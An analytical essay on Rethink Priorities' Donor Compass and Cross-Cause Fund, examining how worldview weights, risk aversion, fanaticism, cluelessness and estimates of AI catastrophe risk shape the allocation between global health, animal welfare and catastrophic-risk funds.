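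Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* goes through the calculation with data from March 2026. Its first example is a worldview that counts only humans. A year of life has a weight of 1, a year of disability averted 0.8, and doubling one person's income for a year 0.3. Effects in the next five years count in full, and the factor then falls in stages until effects more than 500 years away count for a tenth. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first period, 910 in the second, 325 in the third and 65 in the fourth. Multiplying each by its factor and adding them up gives about 12,900, and the other benefits bring the score to 20,024. (These numbers would fit spending of about $1 million, which at $5,000 per life saves 200 children with around 60 years ahead of each.)

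The funds that work on catastrophes have effects of about 10^32 years of life in the last period alone. An expected benefit can't be larger than the total that could be saved, so the model must allow for a future with at least 10^32 years of life. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives comes to about 10^26 years if each life lasts a century. The future in the model is therefore at least a million times larger than theirs.

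### When the best outcomes count for less

The walkthrough then changes only the attitude to risk. A risk-neutral donor takes the plain average of the simulations. An upside-sceptical donor distrusts the most optimistic simulations, so the model gives those less weight. The last column of the table is an average of the other two, for a donor who gives 80% credence to the sceptical view and 20% to the neutral one.

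| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score | Average, 80% sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 | 1.83 × 10^30 |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 | 1.80 × 10^30 |
| Longview AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 | −2.15 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 | 19,842 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 | 17,333 |

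A risk-neutral donor with $10 million should give it all to Sentinel Bio. With $100 million, because of diminishing returns, the donor should give $60 million to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to the nuclear fund. The AI fund gets nothing because its first dollar scores only about a tenth as much as the first dollar to either of the other two.

If the AI fund's score rises in proportion to p, multiplying p by ten brings it almost level with the other two, so a tenfold disagreement about the risk matters a great deal in that comparison. The same disagreement doesn't affect the comparison with GiveWell, because a risk-neutral donor would still favor the AI fund if p were 10^25 times smaller.

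The sceptical profile counts outcomes in full up to the 97.5th percentile of the simulations. Above that, the weight given to outcomes falls exponentially, to 10% halfway to the 99th percentile, 1% at the 99th and zero by the 99.9th. GiveWell's score hardly changes, since its best outcomes aren't very different from its typical ones. The catastrophe funds get almost all their value from a few very large successes, and their scores become negative.

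Discounting the best outcomes can make a fund look harmful instead of merely useless, because some simulated grants backfire and the profile counts that harm in full. Suppose that in 1,000 simulations a grant does nothing 950 times, does one unit of harm 30 times and does three units of good 20 times. The plain average is a benefit of 0.03 units. But the 20 successes are the top 2% of outcomes, so the profile counts only about 3.5% of their value, and the average becomes a loss of about 0.03 units.

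The AI fund's sceptical score is about 25 times as far below zero as its neutral score is above it. The two scores can be used to estimate roughly how much value the sceptical profile removes. The profile's average weight is about 0.98, so the removed part is worth the neutral score minus 0.98 times the sceptical score. For the AI fund, that is about 2.8 × 10^31, more than twice as much as for biosecurity. Everything else adds up to a loss of about 2.7 × 10^31, so the fund's neutral score is a small difference between two huge numbers. If the loss were 5% larger, even a risk-neutral donor should avoid the fund. If it were 40% smaller, the AI fund would be the best of the five.

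That makes the chance of backfiring at least as important as p, and it means a higher p doesn't necessarily help the AI fund. If p scales both the benefit of success and the harm of backfiring, a tenfold increase in p takes the fund's sceptical score from −2.71 × 10^31 to −2.71 × 10^32. The chance of backfiring is also very hard to estimate. Nick Laing commented on the launch post that people still argue about whether those who work on AI risk have done more good or more harm so far.

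### Settling disagreements between worldviews

The donor in the last column, who is 80% sceptical, needs a way to turn two opposite recommendations into one budget. The credence-weighted method divides the money between the two worldviews' recommendations in proportion to the donor's credence in each. Out of $10 million, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Another method, Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness, averages the scores across worldviews and funds whatever has the highest average, so Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million.

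Under the averaging method, the worldview with the largest numbers determines the result. Sentinel Bio ranks first as long as the donor gives the neutral view more than about 4.4% credence. Below that, the biosecurity and nuclear funds have negative averages and GiveWell gets all the money. The AI fund would have a positive average only if the donor gave the neutral view at least about 96% credence.

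Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* surveys other approaches, some of which treat worldviews as voters or as parties to a bargain. Under a simpler one, My Favorite Theory, the donor follows only the most plausible worldview, which here means giving GiveWell the full $10 million. Depending on the approach, a donor with the same beliefs about AI, malaria and risk can give GiveWell 100%, 80% or 0% of the money.

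Nash bargaining selects the budget that maximises the product of the worldviews' gains, each measured from what that worldview would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by a billion doesn't change the selected budget, so a worldview can't gain influence by treating the stakes as astronomical. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* favours bargaining methods for this reason. The organisation also advises against putting more than half of one's credence in any single method.

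Averaging the methods limits the damage that any one of them can do. If the donor gives 90% credence to the credence-weighted method and 10% to the averaging method, Sentinel Bio gets 28% of the money. An even split would raise that to 60%. The choice of split changes the budget a lot, but it is much harder to research than the cost of a malaria net, and there is no agreed way to make it.

The walkthrough's last example adds animals. It divides $100 million among three groups of worldviews: risk-neutral longtermists with 45% credence, upside-sceptical animal advocates with 40%, and upside-sceptical donors who count only humans with 15%. The advocates give a year of chicken suffering a weight of 0.4 and a year of shrimp suffering 0.1. Under the credence-weighted method, animal funds receive $40 million, Sentinel Bio $27 million, the nuclear fund $18 million and GiveWell $15 million. The AI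 fund gets nothing in this or any other example in the walkthrough. The real Cross-Cause Fund supports the AI fund because it uses more varied worldviews and methods than the walkthrough.

### The AI discount

The launch version also discounted the scores of every fund except those for AI work, because a donor should expect less from, for example, a ten-year campaign for hens if AI may end or transform the world in five years. Under a worldview with a 10% probability of near-term AI catastrophe, the other funds' scores would fall by 10%.

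The default discount was 40%. A commenter who doubted that 46% of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare work asked where the 40% came from. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, replied that he had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI labs, and had combined their answers with his own judgement. He would like to replace this estimate with one from a formal survey or a panel of experts.

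Davis said the discount covers both extinction and changes that would make today's charities pointless, so the 40% is not an estimate of p. If the discount covered only catastrophe, changes in p would have little effect through it. Raising p from 1% to 10% would reduce the other funds from 99% of their full value to 90%, a fall of about an eleventh, but might multiply the AI fund's own score by ten.

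He also reported that raising the discount from 40% to 90% hardly changes the share for animal welfare, gives AI little more, and reduces the share for catastrophic risks as a whole.

This is surprising at first, because the other funds go from 60% of their full value to 10%, which makes AI six times as attractive relative to each of them. In the walkthrough's neutral scores, a 90% discount lowers Sentinel Bio to 1.12 × 10^30, while the AI fund stays at 1.10 × 10^30. A risk-neutral longtermist would still give the first dollars to biosecurity, though AI would soon get a share as returns diminished. The allocation under an upside-sceptical worldview wouldn't change at all. GiveWell's score would fall to about 1,980, but the AI fund's would still be negative, however large the discount on other work. As Davis pointed out, a donor needs a certain attitude to risk before AI work looks good, and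 discounting the alternatives doesn't change that attitude.

The discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work, which Davis thought was probably why the total for catastrophic risks fell. That can't be the whole explanation, because work on hens and biosecurity loses the same proportion of its value, so a worldview that ranks biosecurity above hens at 40% should still do so at 90%. The bargaining between worldviews may account for the rest. As the discount rises, risk-neutral worldviews favour moving money from biosecurity to AI, which is about 50 times as harmful by sceptical worldviews' estimates. A compromise acceptable to all of them might then include less work on catastrophes of any kind.

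The result is reassuring for a donor who worries that the 40% was a guess, since a much larger discount would lead to a similar budget. It is less informative about p, because the test made other causes less valuable without changing the AI fund's own effects, and a change in the estimated risk would matter mainly through those effects.

### How the model changed after launch

As of November 2026, Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a substantially different version, still with an assumed budget of $200 million and steps of $2 million.

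| Part of the model | At launch, May 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for combining worldviews | nine | six |
| Effect of AI on other work | one discount, 40% by default | a separate multiplier for each fund, with extinction risk handled elsewhere |
| Effects in later periods | one discount factor per period | one factor for effects that fade, another for effects nobody can predict |
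| Animals | one moral weight per species | a probability that the animal matters at all, and a weight if it does |
| Attitudes to extreme results | one risk profile | a sceptical profile and a separate risk profile |

The multipliers fix the worst feature of the old discount, which treated every non-AI fund alike and so couldn't change how those funds compared with each other. A multiplier can now be above 1 if AI is likely to make a fund's work more effective. In the launch discussion, Davis suggested that AI might make it much cheaper to monitor how farms treat animals. If a donor gave hen campaigns a multiplier of 1.2 for that reason and gave nets 0.5, the campaigns would become 2.4 times as attractive relative to nets as they were before the multipliers.

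Biosecurity could also have its own multiplier. Davis noted that some AI catastrophes might involve engineered pathogens, in which case stockpiles of protective equipment would also help against AI. Separating extinction from the multipliers should make the effect of p easier to see, because a donor can raise the chance of extinction without also assuming that AI will make malaria charities obsolete.

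The new treatment of animals matters mainly to risk-averse people. The old version could give the same weight of 0.5 to a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain and to one that certainly feels half as much pain as a human. Only helping the first chicken is a gamble, but with equal weights, the two were treated the same even under a risk-averse worldview.

### Where the money goes

At launch, the fund gave 46% of its money to animal welfare, according to the commenter who objected to that figure. In August another reader of the Rethink Priorities post complained that animals were getting 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and AI risk twice as much as public health. Those ratios imply about 45% for animals, 36% for catastrophic risks and 18% for global health, so the split seems to have changed little by then. (The reader mentions only AI, but there would be nothing left for biosecurity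 and nuclear work unless the 36% includes them.)

The Cross-Cause Fund's share for catastrophic risks is close to Coefficient Giving's in 2025. The two differ more in their approach to hens. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* warns that the split among the funds for catastrophic risks is less certain than the rest of the allocation, because it depends on how dangerous each threat is compared with the others.

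Rethink Priorities says the animal share is large because farmed animals are extremely numerous, some campaigns help very many of them per dollar, and the results are easier to observe than a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The last reason is important because the model includes so many sceptical worldviews. Animal welfare doesn't take the whole budget because longtermist worldviews prioritise protecting future people, and because animals may matter much less than humans. Global health funds can also absorb more money before their returns fall.

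The same page explains why AI doesn't get all the money despite its potential scale. Many AI projects are speculative, and even if AI transforms the world in ten years, that won't help a child who has malaria now. A little risk aversion, or doubt about whether anyone can predict effects on the far future, is enough to favour a mixed budget. The walkthrough supports this last claim, but also shows that the mixture depends on a method that lets the sceptics keep control of their share.

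AI also affects when to donate. Rethink Priorities thinks transformative AI is plausible within a decade and could produce very large investment returns, so risk-neutral donors have reason to save a fair amount of their money for later. But it suggests that donors give more now if they are concerned about AI safety or if they think transformative AI is unlikely in the next decade. A donor who becomes more worried about catastrophe might therefore increase this year's AI budget by saving less, without changing their spending on other causes.

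The fund is still tiny compared with the $200 million budget it assumes. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round distributed more than $700,000, which is about 0.35% of that budget and less than a single step of the model. Rethink Priorities argues that each gift is part of what a very large donor would give, so it should follow the split for $200 million. This is reasonable if other donors with similar aims will supply the rest. Otherwise, the money should probably be more concentrated within each cause, as when the longtermist in the walkthrough gave the first $10 million to Sentinel Bio and added the nuclear fund only with a larger budget.

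The small sums also affect how much modelling is worth paying for. The FAQ says that for a funder allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending a million dollars on a model. On $200 million, however, that improvement is worth only $2,000, and it would take a 0.5% improvement to cover the cost. Causes differ so much that 0.5% is still a modest requirement, but the same improvement on $700,000 would not cover the cost. The case for the model therefore depends on the fund growing or on larger donors copying its methods.

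### Disputes about the inputs

A reader named Clara asked whether the results were very sensitive to the weight given to effects beyond 500 years, including a weight of zero. Laura Duffy, who works on the model, agreed that they could be. The walkthrough uses a weight of 0.1. Cutting it to 0.001 would divide Sentinel Bio's score by 100, but that score would still be far above GiveWell's. GiveWell would score higher only if the weight were below about 2 × 10^−28. A risk-neutral donor who chooses 0.01 instead of 0.1 to be cautious about the far future would therefore still, in practice, be deciding based only on the far future.

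Duffy's main reply was that the fund doesn't rely on one weight. At launch, five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, placed no value on anything more than a century away. She also pointed out that concern for the far future might lead a very risk-averse donor to avoid some catastrophe funds, since a grant that accidentally raised the risk of extinction would do enormous harm.

Duffy acknowledged that the model largely adopts the time of perils hypothesis, partly because it makes the calculation manageable and partly because many people in the field believe it. She accepted that the risk might instead stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly, and she would like future versions to include those possibilities. Thorstad's work shows that a constant high risk would remove most of the astronomical value that drives the neutral scores. Duffy also thought the year 1,000,000 should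 have a lower weight than the year 501, but the model can't weight them differently because it uses a single number for everything after 500 years.

Vasco Grilo, another commenter, asked why the model includes effects 500 years from now but leaves out effects on soil insects. Changes in animal feed affect how much land people farm, and so how many ants and termites live in the soil. He estimated that hen campaigns may affect these insects much more than they affect hens, for better or worse. Duffy answered that researchers have ways to model extinction and broadly agree that preventing it is good, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil insects is good or bad. Laing thought people were so clueless about both that the model should include neither. Duffy's distinction is reasonable for a first version, but people can agree that extinction is bad without knowing which grants make it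 less likely.

Grilo also noticed a gap in the Donor Compass quiz. One answer gives animals no weight, and the next gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's weight. Someone who weights animals by neuron count would choose about a millionth, 1,000 times lower. Davis replied that the quiz is deliberately simple and that such users should try the advanced mode. Since shrimp and insects are so numerous, even small changes in these weights can redirect a lot of money, so the quiz may give the wrong result to quite a few people who care about animals only slightly.

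Grilo, commenting on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the forum version of Webster's post, objected that the cost-effectiveness estimate for The Humane League's cage-free campaigns was based on past averages, although donors need to know what the next dollar will do. Duffy agreed. Her estimate of about 10 hens helped per dollar combined two sources. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, estimated 11 hens per dollar, with a range from 2 to 44. The Humane League's own figure was 2 hens per dollar. Duffy multiplied this by between 6 and 15 because the campaigns bring reforms forward by several years, then cut the result by 70% because returns have probably fallen.

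Grilo replied that the first estimate needed a cut as well. Applying the full 70% to it would roughly halve the combined figure, a much smaller change than the roughly fifteenfold effect of choosing between Duffy's two moral weights for a hen. Both estimates are far below the 200 hens per dollar that Open Philanthropy used in 2016.

Laing's biggest concern was the people who built the model. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess the researchers' backgrounds, and concluded that half the team had been strong advocates for animals while nobody had a special interest in global health. He argued that even excellent researchers, making perhaps hundreds of subjective choices, could end up favouring the causes they already preferred. He compared them to the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman, who both did first-rate work and often reached opposite conclusions.

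Davis answered that Laing had the wrong list of people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis himself had started a global health charity, managed an animal welfare fund and supported many AI projects. He doubted that any effective altruist organisation was unbiased, including his own, and said it published its assumptions for that reason. He said supporters of each cause had accused the team of favouring the others. He wanted critics to identify a specific input that was wrong.

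The request is fair, and Grilo's comments show that it can work. It doesn't fully answer Laing, because many defensible choices can together lean in one direction even if none is a mistake. This risk seems greatest for moral weights, where anyone can see which causes a higher number will help, and smaller for choices like the bargaining method, whose effect on the budget is hard to predict.

Rethink Priorities has also received grants from the organisations behind six of the eight funds in the model, and GiveWell has paid it for research. Rethink Priorities discloses these payments, plays no part in the organisations' grantmaking and makes its own estimates of what the funds achieve. Independent researchers could check those estimates, but Laing and Davis agreed that no other group was doing comparable work.

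As of November 2026, Rethink Priorities was still preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis, which would show how the recommended budget responds to each input. The organization already considers animal weights, attitudes to risk and doubts about predicting the far future at least as important as cost-effectiveness. Davis's test of the discount is so far the closest thing to a published experiment on beliefs about AI. To see how a higher p changes the Cross-Cause Fund's budget, a donor would have to change the AI fund's estimated effects, which the model keeps the same whatever worldview the donor chooses.

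## The case for giving the risk level little weight

A donor can think an AI catastrophe fairly likely and still give most of their money to malaria nets or hens. The formula for good done per dollar averages over everything a grant might achieve, and it assumes the grant does more good than harm. Some donors reject the averaging, and others doubt that anybody knows which AI grants help. Neither complaint goes away if the estimate of p is right. (Doubts about the estimates themselves are a separate matter.)

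### Three kinds of risk aversion

Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, begins with a choice between two gifts. The safe gift has a 99% chance of saving 10 people. The long shot has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody. A donor who maximises expected value chooses the long shot because it saves 12 people on average, compared with 9.9 for the safe gift.

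Donors who want their own gift to make a difference will probably choose the safe option, since the long shot will almost certainly achieve nothing. Donors who care most about avoiding the worst outcomes may lean the other way. They might choose a 1% chance of saving 900 people, which saves 9 on average, over a safe gift that saves 10, because 900 deaths are so much worse than 10.

Other people dislike unknown probabilities. Duffy imagines a gift with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of killing 1,800. On average it saves a net 18 people, more than either of the other gifts. But if both chances are really 2%, on average it kills 12 more people than it saves. A donor who doesn't trust the estimates would rather not make the gift.

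Duffy applied these attitudes to nets, animal campaigns and four hypothetical projects that reduce existential risk in general. The risky projects have larger average effects than the conservative ones, but are more likely to do nothing or to backfire. The projects' effects last either 100 to 1,000 years (shorter) or 10,000 to 100,000 years (longer). The table ranks the options by her scores, using Rethink Priorities' higher weights for animals. In the table, "harmful" means worse than doing nothing.

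| Option | Plain average | Avoiding the worst | Making a difference | Disliking unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, longer effect | 1 | 1 | harmful | harmful |
| Conservative project, longer effect | 2 | 2 | harmful | 1 |
| Shrimp ammonia | 3= | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Risky project, shorter effect | 3= | 5 | harmful | harmful |
| Cage-free campaigns | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Conservative project, shorter effect | 6 | 6 | harmful | 3 |
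| Shrimp stunning | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Malaria nets | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

(The middle two attitudes are at moderate strength, and the last is at the higher of two levels she tested.)

A donor's wish to avoid the worst outcomes can therefore favour AI work, so it is no reason to ignore the estimated risk of AI catastrophe. It also strengthens the case for cage-free campaigns, because billions of hens already suffer in cages, and this donor wants to prevent that too. The top-ranked project scores about 80 times as high as cage-free campaigns on the plain average, but only about 16 times as high for this donor.

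Wanting to make a difference weakens the case for existential risk projects much more. Duffy describes a donor who would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if that chance were at least 3%. A risk-neutral donor would accept any chance above 1%, so this caution is fairly mild, but it is enough to rule out all four of the existential risk projects.

One simple rule that fits this donor's answer raises every chance of success to the power of 1.31, which turns 3% into 1%. In the worked example, with p at 10%, the $100 million AI grant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which the rule reduces to about 1 in 3.7 million. The 82,000 expected lives then count as about 2,200, and the cost of each rises from $1,220 to about $45,000. The break-even risk level, above which AI beats nets, rises from 2.4% to about 53%. Changes in p still affect the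 grant's value more for this donor than for a risk-neutral one, since cutting p from 10% to 1% makes the grant about 20 times less valuable instead of 10.

That calculation leaves out the chance of doing harm, which would make the result worse. In Duffy's study of the next few generations for Rethink Priorities, six of the nine projects she considers at least possible have a 45% chance of raising the risk if they affect it at all. Under slight difference-making risk aversion, all six count as harmful. The other three have a 90% chance of lowering the risk if they affect it, and mostly still count as beneficial.

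The results depend heavily on what counts as a difference. In the "making a difference" column, a project gets credit only if it stops a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In the last column, it gets credit for lowering the probability of one, with more weight on pessimistic estimates of the reduction. By that measure, the conservative project with the longer effect does about 40 times as much good as cage-free campaigns. Giving credit for the lower probability seems more sensible, because nobody can ever check whether a particular grant averted a disaster.

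Difference-making aversion can also lead donors to choose worse prospects for the people they want to help. For example, a hospital might have an even chance of saving 10 patients this week or none. Gift A would save 10 more in either case, for a total of 20 or 10. Gift B would save no more in the good week and 21 in the bad one, for a total of 10 or 21. B is better for the patients, because each gift leaves an even chance of 10 survivors and B's other total is higher. A donor who is afraid enough of achieving nothing will still pick A.

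Its defenders can say that people reasonably care about having actually helped. If philanthropists spent everything on an AI disaster that was never coming, they would have let children die for nothing, and it's hard to dismiss that concern as vanity. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the Rethink Priorities research, said she had briefly found this attitude plausible but had since become less inclined towards it, while her dislike of unknown probabilities had grown. Much of the value of existential risk work comes from something like a one-in-a-million chance of success, and she couldn't know whether the real figure was one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion.

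### Tiny chances of vast good

Another argument against relying on the average is that a tiny chance of something vast should never outweigh a near-certain good. Philosophers call the opposite view fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any modest good and any tiny probability, some prize is large enough that the tiny chance of winning it is better than having the modest good for certain.

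Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either buy malaria nets, which would certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. It has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100 and the nets would save a billion people. Most people find it absurd to choose the research, and Wilkinson admits that he shares this intuition.

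He defends fanaticism anyway because he thinks rejecting it is worse. Suppose a donor is certain to save 20,000 people, and is offered a trade that lowers the chance of success by one per cent of its current level but doubles the number saved. Nearly everyone should accept. But after 1,146 such trades the chance is below 1 in 100,000, so anyone who rejects that final gamble has to turn down at least one of these attractive trades. Another way to avoid fanaticism is to say that extra lives count for less when there are already many. Then the choice between nets and research could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant to a donor today.

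These are real drawbacks, though a donor may reasonably prefer them to positronium. For a budget, it matters more whether AI safety involves tiny probabilities at all. A p of several per cent isn't tiny, but the chance that one particular grant averts the catastrophe is far smaller. Thornley (2026) makes this point in the title of a post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises an astronomical reward by magic, and "p(doom)" is the usual nickname for p. Thornley argues that AI safety isn't a mugging in practice, because one person's chance of making the difference isn't that small.

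In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen mentions several proposed cut-offs below which a probability should be ignored. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton 1 in 2 quadrillion.

Buffon's cut-off excludes the $100 million AI grant at any p below 100%, while Monton's would include it even if p were one in a million. Under Condorcet's, the grant passes only if p is above about 6.9%, so a donor who revised p from 10% to 1% would go from counting the grant in full to ignoring it completely. It's hard to believe that good reasoning works like this. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks. The grant has the same chance of success when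 p is 1%.

Whether a gift falls below these cut-offs also depends on whether one assesses it alone or together with others. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a great many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth, although firing all the systems would almost certainly have stopped it. A commenter on Thornley's post makes the same point about someone who can repeat a long-odds gamble so often that an overall gain is almost certain. A rule against tiny chances therefore has to be applied to what donors achieve together. If all AI safety grants combined removed 5% of a 10% risk, they would have a 1 in 200 chance of averting the catastrophe, which is above even Buffon's cut-off.

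This is a good reply to a donor who belongs to a large group and would follow the group's policy, but it doesn't change what one donor's money adds. Someone deciding alone about $100 million still faces odds of 1 in 100,000, and other people's giving is a strange reason to count a chance that the donor would otherwise ignore.

Excluding the most extravagant futures, such as those with space settlement or digital minds, makes less difference than one might expect. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) examines the worry that longtermism rests on tiny probabilities. In the interview, Kosonen concludes that even without these developments, the future would hold enough people for the longtermist argument to work. Greaves and MacAskill's Earth-only estimate supports her conclusion, with AI grants still 4,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets. So if fanaticism is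 a problem for AI grants, it is because each grant has only a small chance of working.

Some moral theories do not add up benefits across people. Contractualists think an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, and Rethink Priorities argues that this favours the surest global health programmes over work on existential risk, even where the latter has the higher expected value. The AI grant lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, whereas a net can lower one child's risk by far more, so the child has the stronger claim. If p were ten times higher, each person's claim to AI safety would be ten times stronger, but still not very strong.

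### When nobody knows whether a grant helps

Tarsney (2022) built models in which an action's effects become harder to predict further into the future. Longtermism did well in these models for donors willing to rely on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But on some plausible views of the world, its advantage came largely from those probabilities.

Cluelessness is a deeper problem. A clueless donor has no good reason to think that a grant's long-run effects are good on balance, so they can't tell whether the estimate should be positive or negative. Suppose the $100 million either removes 0.03% of the AI risk or adds 0.03%. If it has a 55% chance of helping and p is 10%, it saves 24,600 lives on average, slightly more than the 20,000 that nets would save. If it has a 45% chance of helping, it causes 24,600 deaths on average. At a p of 1%, both figures are ten times smaller. A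 higher p makes the expected effect larger but doesn't show whether the grant helps or harms.

A high p still gives a clueless donor an excellent reason to pay for research into which AI grants work. If the donor thinks a grant is equally likely to help or harm, they will buy nets instead. If researchers could find out for certain which it would do, the donor would fund the grant if it helps and buy nets if it doesn't. That would save an extra 113,000 lives on average when p is 10%, but only 2,300 when p is 1%.

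One objection is that malaria nets have unknown long-run effects too. The children they save will grow up, eat meat, have children of their own and perhaps invent things. A donor who avoids AI safety because its consequences are unforeseeable seems to have the same reason to avoid funding nets. One answer is that nets have a large, well-measured benefit now, and the donor can assume that their unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad. But this answer works only if the donor can't assume the same about AI grants, which requires specific reasons to think those grants do harm.

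*Better difference-making views* argues that donors who combine this kind of doubt with difference-making aversion may have to favour doing nothing at all. Suppose that giving and not giving each carry a 1% chance of setting off, through some chain of accidents, a storm that kills 100 people, but the storms would be different ones. The risks cancel on average, but a donor who minds causing deaths more than they value preventing them will still count this against giving. This implication looks more like a reason to drop the aversion than a reason to stop giving.

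### Whether safety money has sped up AI

The reason people usually give is that AI safety work has helped to build more powerful AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, in a partnership that also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Critics say this gave money and respectability to a company that then led the commercial race. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have grown anyway, since $30 million was trivial next to the billions it later raised from Microsoft, and that the board seat was a rare chance to influence the company.

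The other common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly as a step towards safer systems, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers, has argued that cruder methods would have worked nearly as well commercially, and that researchers must solve the basic safety problems before they can make much progress on harder ones. That's plausible, but both his argument and the critics' depend on claims about what would have happened otherwise.

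Money can also do harm indirectly. If a donor pays for an organisation's safety team, the organisation can move its own funds to riskier work.

It wouldn't take much acceleration to cancel the benefit of a grant. Assume that an extra year to prepare would remove 2% of the AI risk. The worked example's grant removes 0.01%, so if it also brings dangerous AI forward by about two days, it achieves nothing overall. The two days are the same whether p is 1% or 10%, because p multiplies the benefit and the harm equally. (Rethink Priorities' walkthrough gave its AI fund a negative score under a sceptical worldview partly because some simulated grants backfire.)

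Many grants have no obvious way to speed anything up, however alarming the two-day figure sounds. Clatterbuck, who warned that she was speculating, sorted some AI work by how safe it looks to a risk-averse donor. She thought governance and evaluations, which test systems for dangerous abilities, looked fairly safe. A pause in development looked riskier, since less scrupulous developers might catch up. Designing new systems that act on their own looked bad under most kinds of risk aversion, even if the expected value was high. The acceleration argument seems strong against research that makes AI more useful to its developers but rather weak against other work, so it supports choosing AI grants carefully more than avoiding them all.

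### What each of these donors would fund

Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes would still fund AI safety, provided the grants are unlikely to backfire. Clatterbuck adds that extinction may not be the worst outcome. Humanity could survive for a very long time under a miserable AI dictatorship, or with far more factory farming than today. This donor might therefore also fund work on who controls AI and campaigns for animals.

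Donors who want their own gift to make a difference would choose cage-free campaigns if they accept Rethink Priorities' weights for hens, and probably bed nets if they give animals much less weight. They also have a reason to split their money, because doing so raises the chance of at least one success even when it doesn't raise the average benefit.

A donor who dislikes unknown probabilities would look for grants that are useful whatever happens. Clatterbuck's best examples are protective equipment and air filters, which prevent ordinary illness even if no extreme pandemic occurs and are very unlikely to cause one. Among AI grants, this donor would start with evaluations and also fund research that narrows the risk estimates.

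Donors who refuse to act on tiny chances of success would buy bed nets or fund hen welfare campaigns when giving alone. They might contribute to AI safety through a large pool of donors if its combined chance of success were above their cut-off. Donors who cannot tell which AI grants help would fund work with benefits they can measure soon, as well as research to find out which grants help. Only the research budget should grow as the estimated risk of AI catastrophe rises.

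Rethink Priorities now compares its options under several decision theories to find those that do well under most of them. Cage-free campaigns meet this test best. Duffy's study found them harmful only at the highest level it tested of one form of risk aversion, though a donor who doubts that anyone can predict indirect effects could still worry about the ants and termites in the fields where the feed is grown.

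## Which probability counts, and how it is split between AI, pandemics and nuclear war

Donors who let p guide a budget still have to choose a value for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven well-known people, ranging from under 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy). The gap exists partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

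Paul Christiano, for example, is on the list at 46%. In 2019 he had said about 10%, according to Aird (2020), who collected estimates of existential risk in a public database. The 10% was how much of the future's expected value humanity would lose by failing to align AI. The 46% was the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future, by any route, soon after building powerful AI. He could have held both views on the same day. (He also said of his 2019 numbers, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers.")

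### Outcome, date and safety effort

Before using a published estimate to set a budget, a donor needs to know what outcome it covers, by what date, and how much safety work it assumes.

Even when the same people answer, p can differ severalfold depending on which outcome they are asked about. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, who were either experts or superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives median estimates for the period to 2100, from the results released with *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

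| Cause | Experts, catastrophe | Experts, extinction | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 3% | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 20% | 6% | 9% | 1% |

The experts think a catastrophe from AI is four times as likely as extinction from AI. For nuclear war, they think catastrophe is nearly 15 times as likely as extinction. The superforecasters rank AI and nuclear war differently depending on the outcome. They think nuclear war is about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. A longtermist and a donor who counts only present lives could therefore both fully accept the superforecasters' estimates and still disagree about which problem is bigger.

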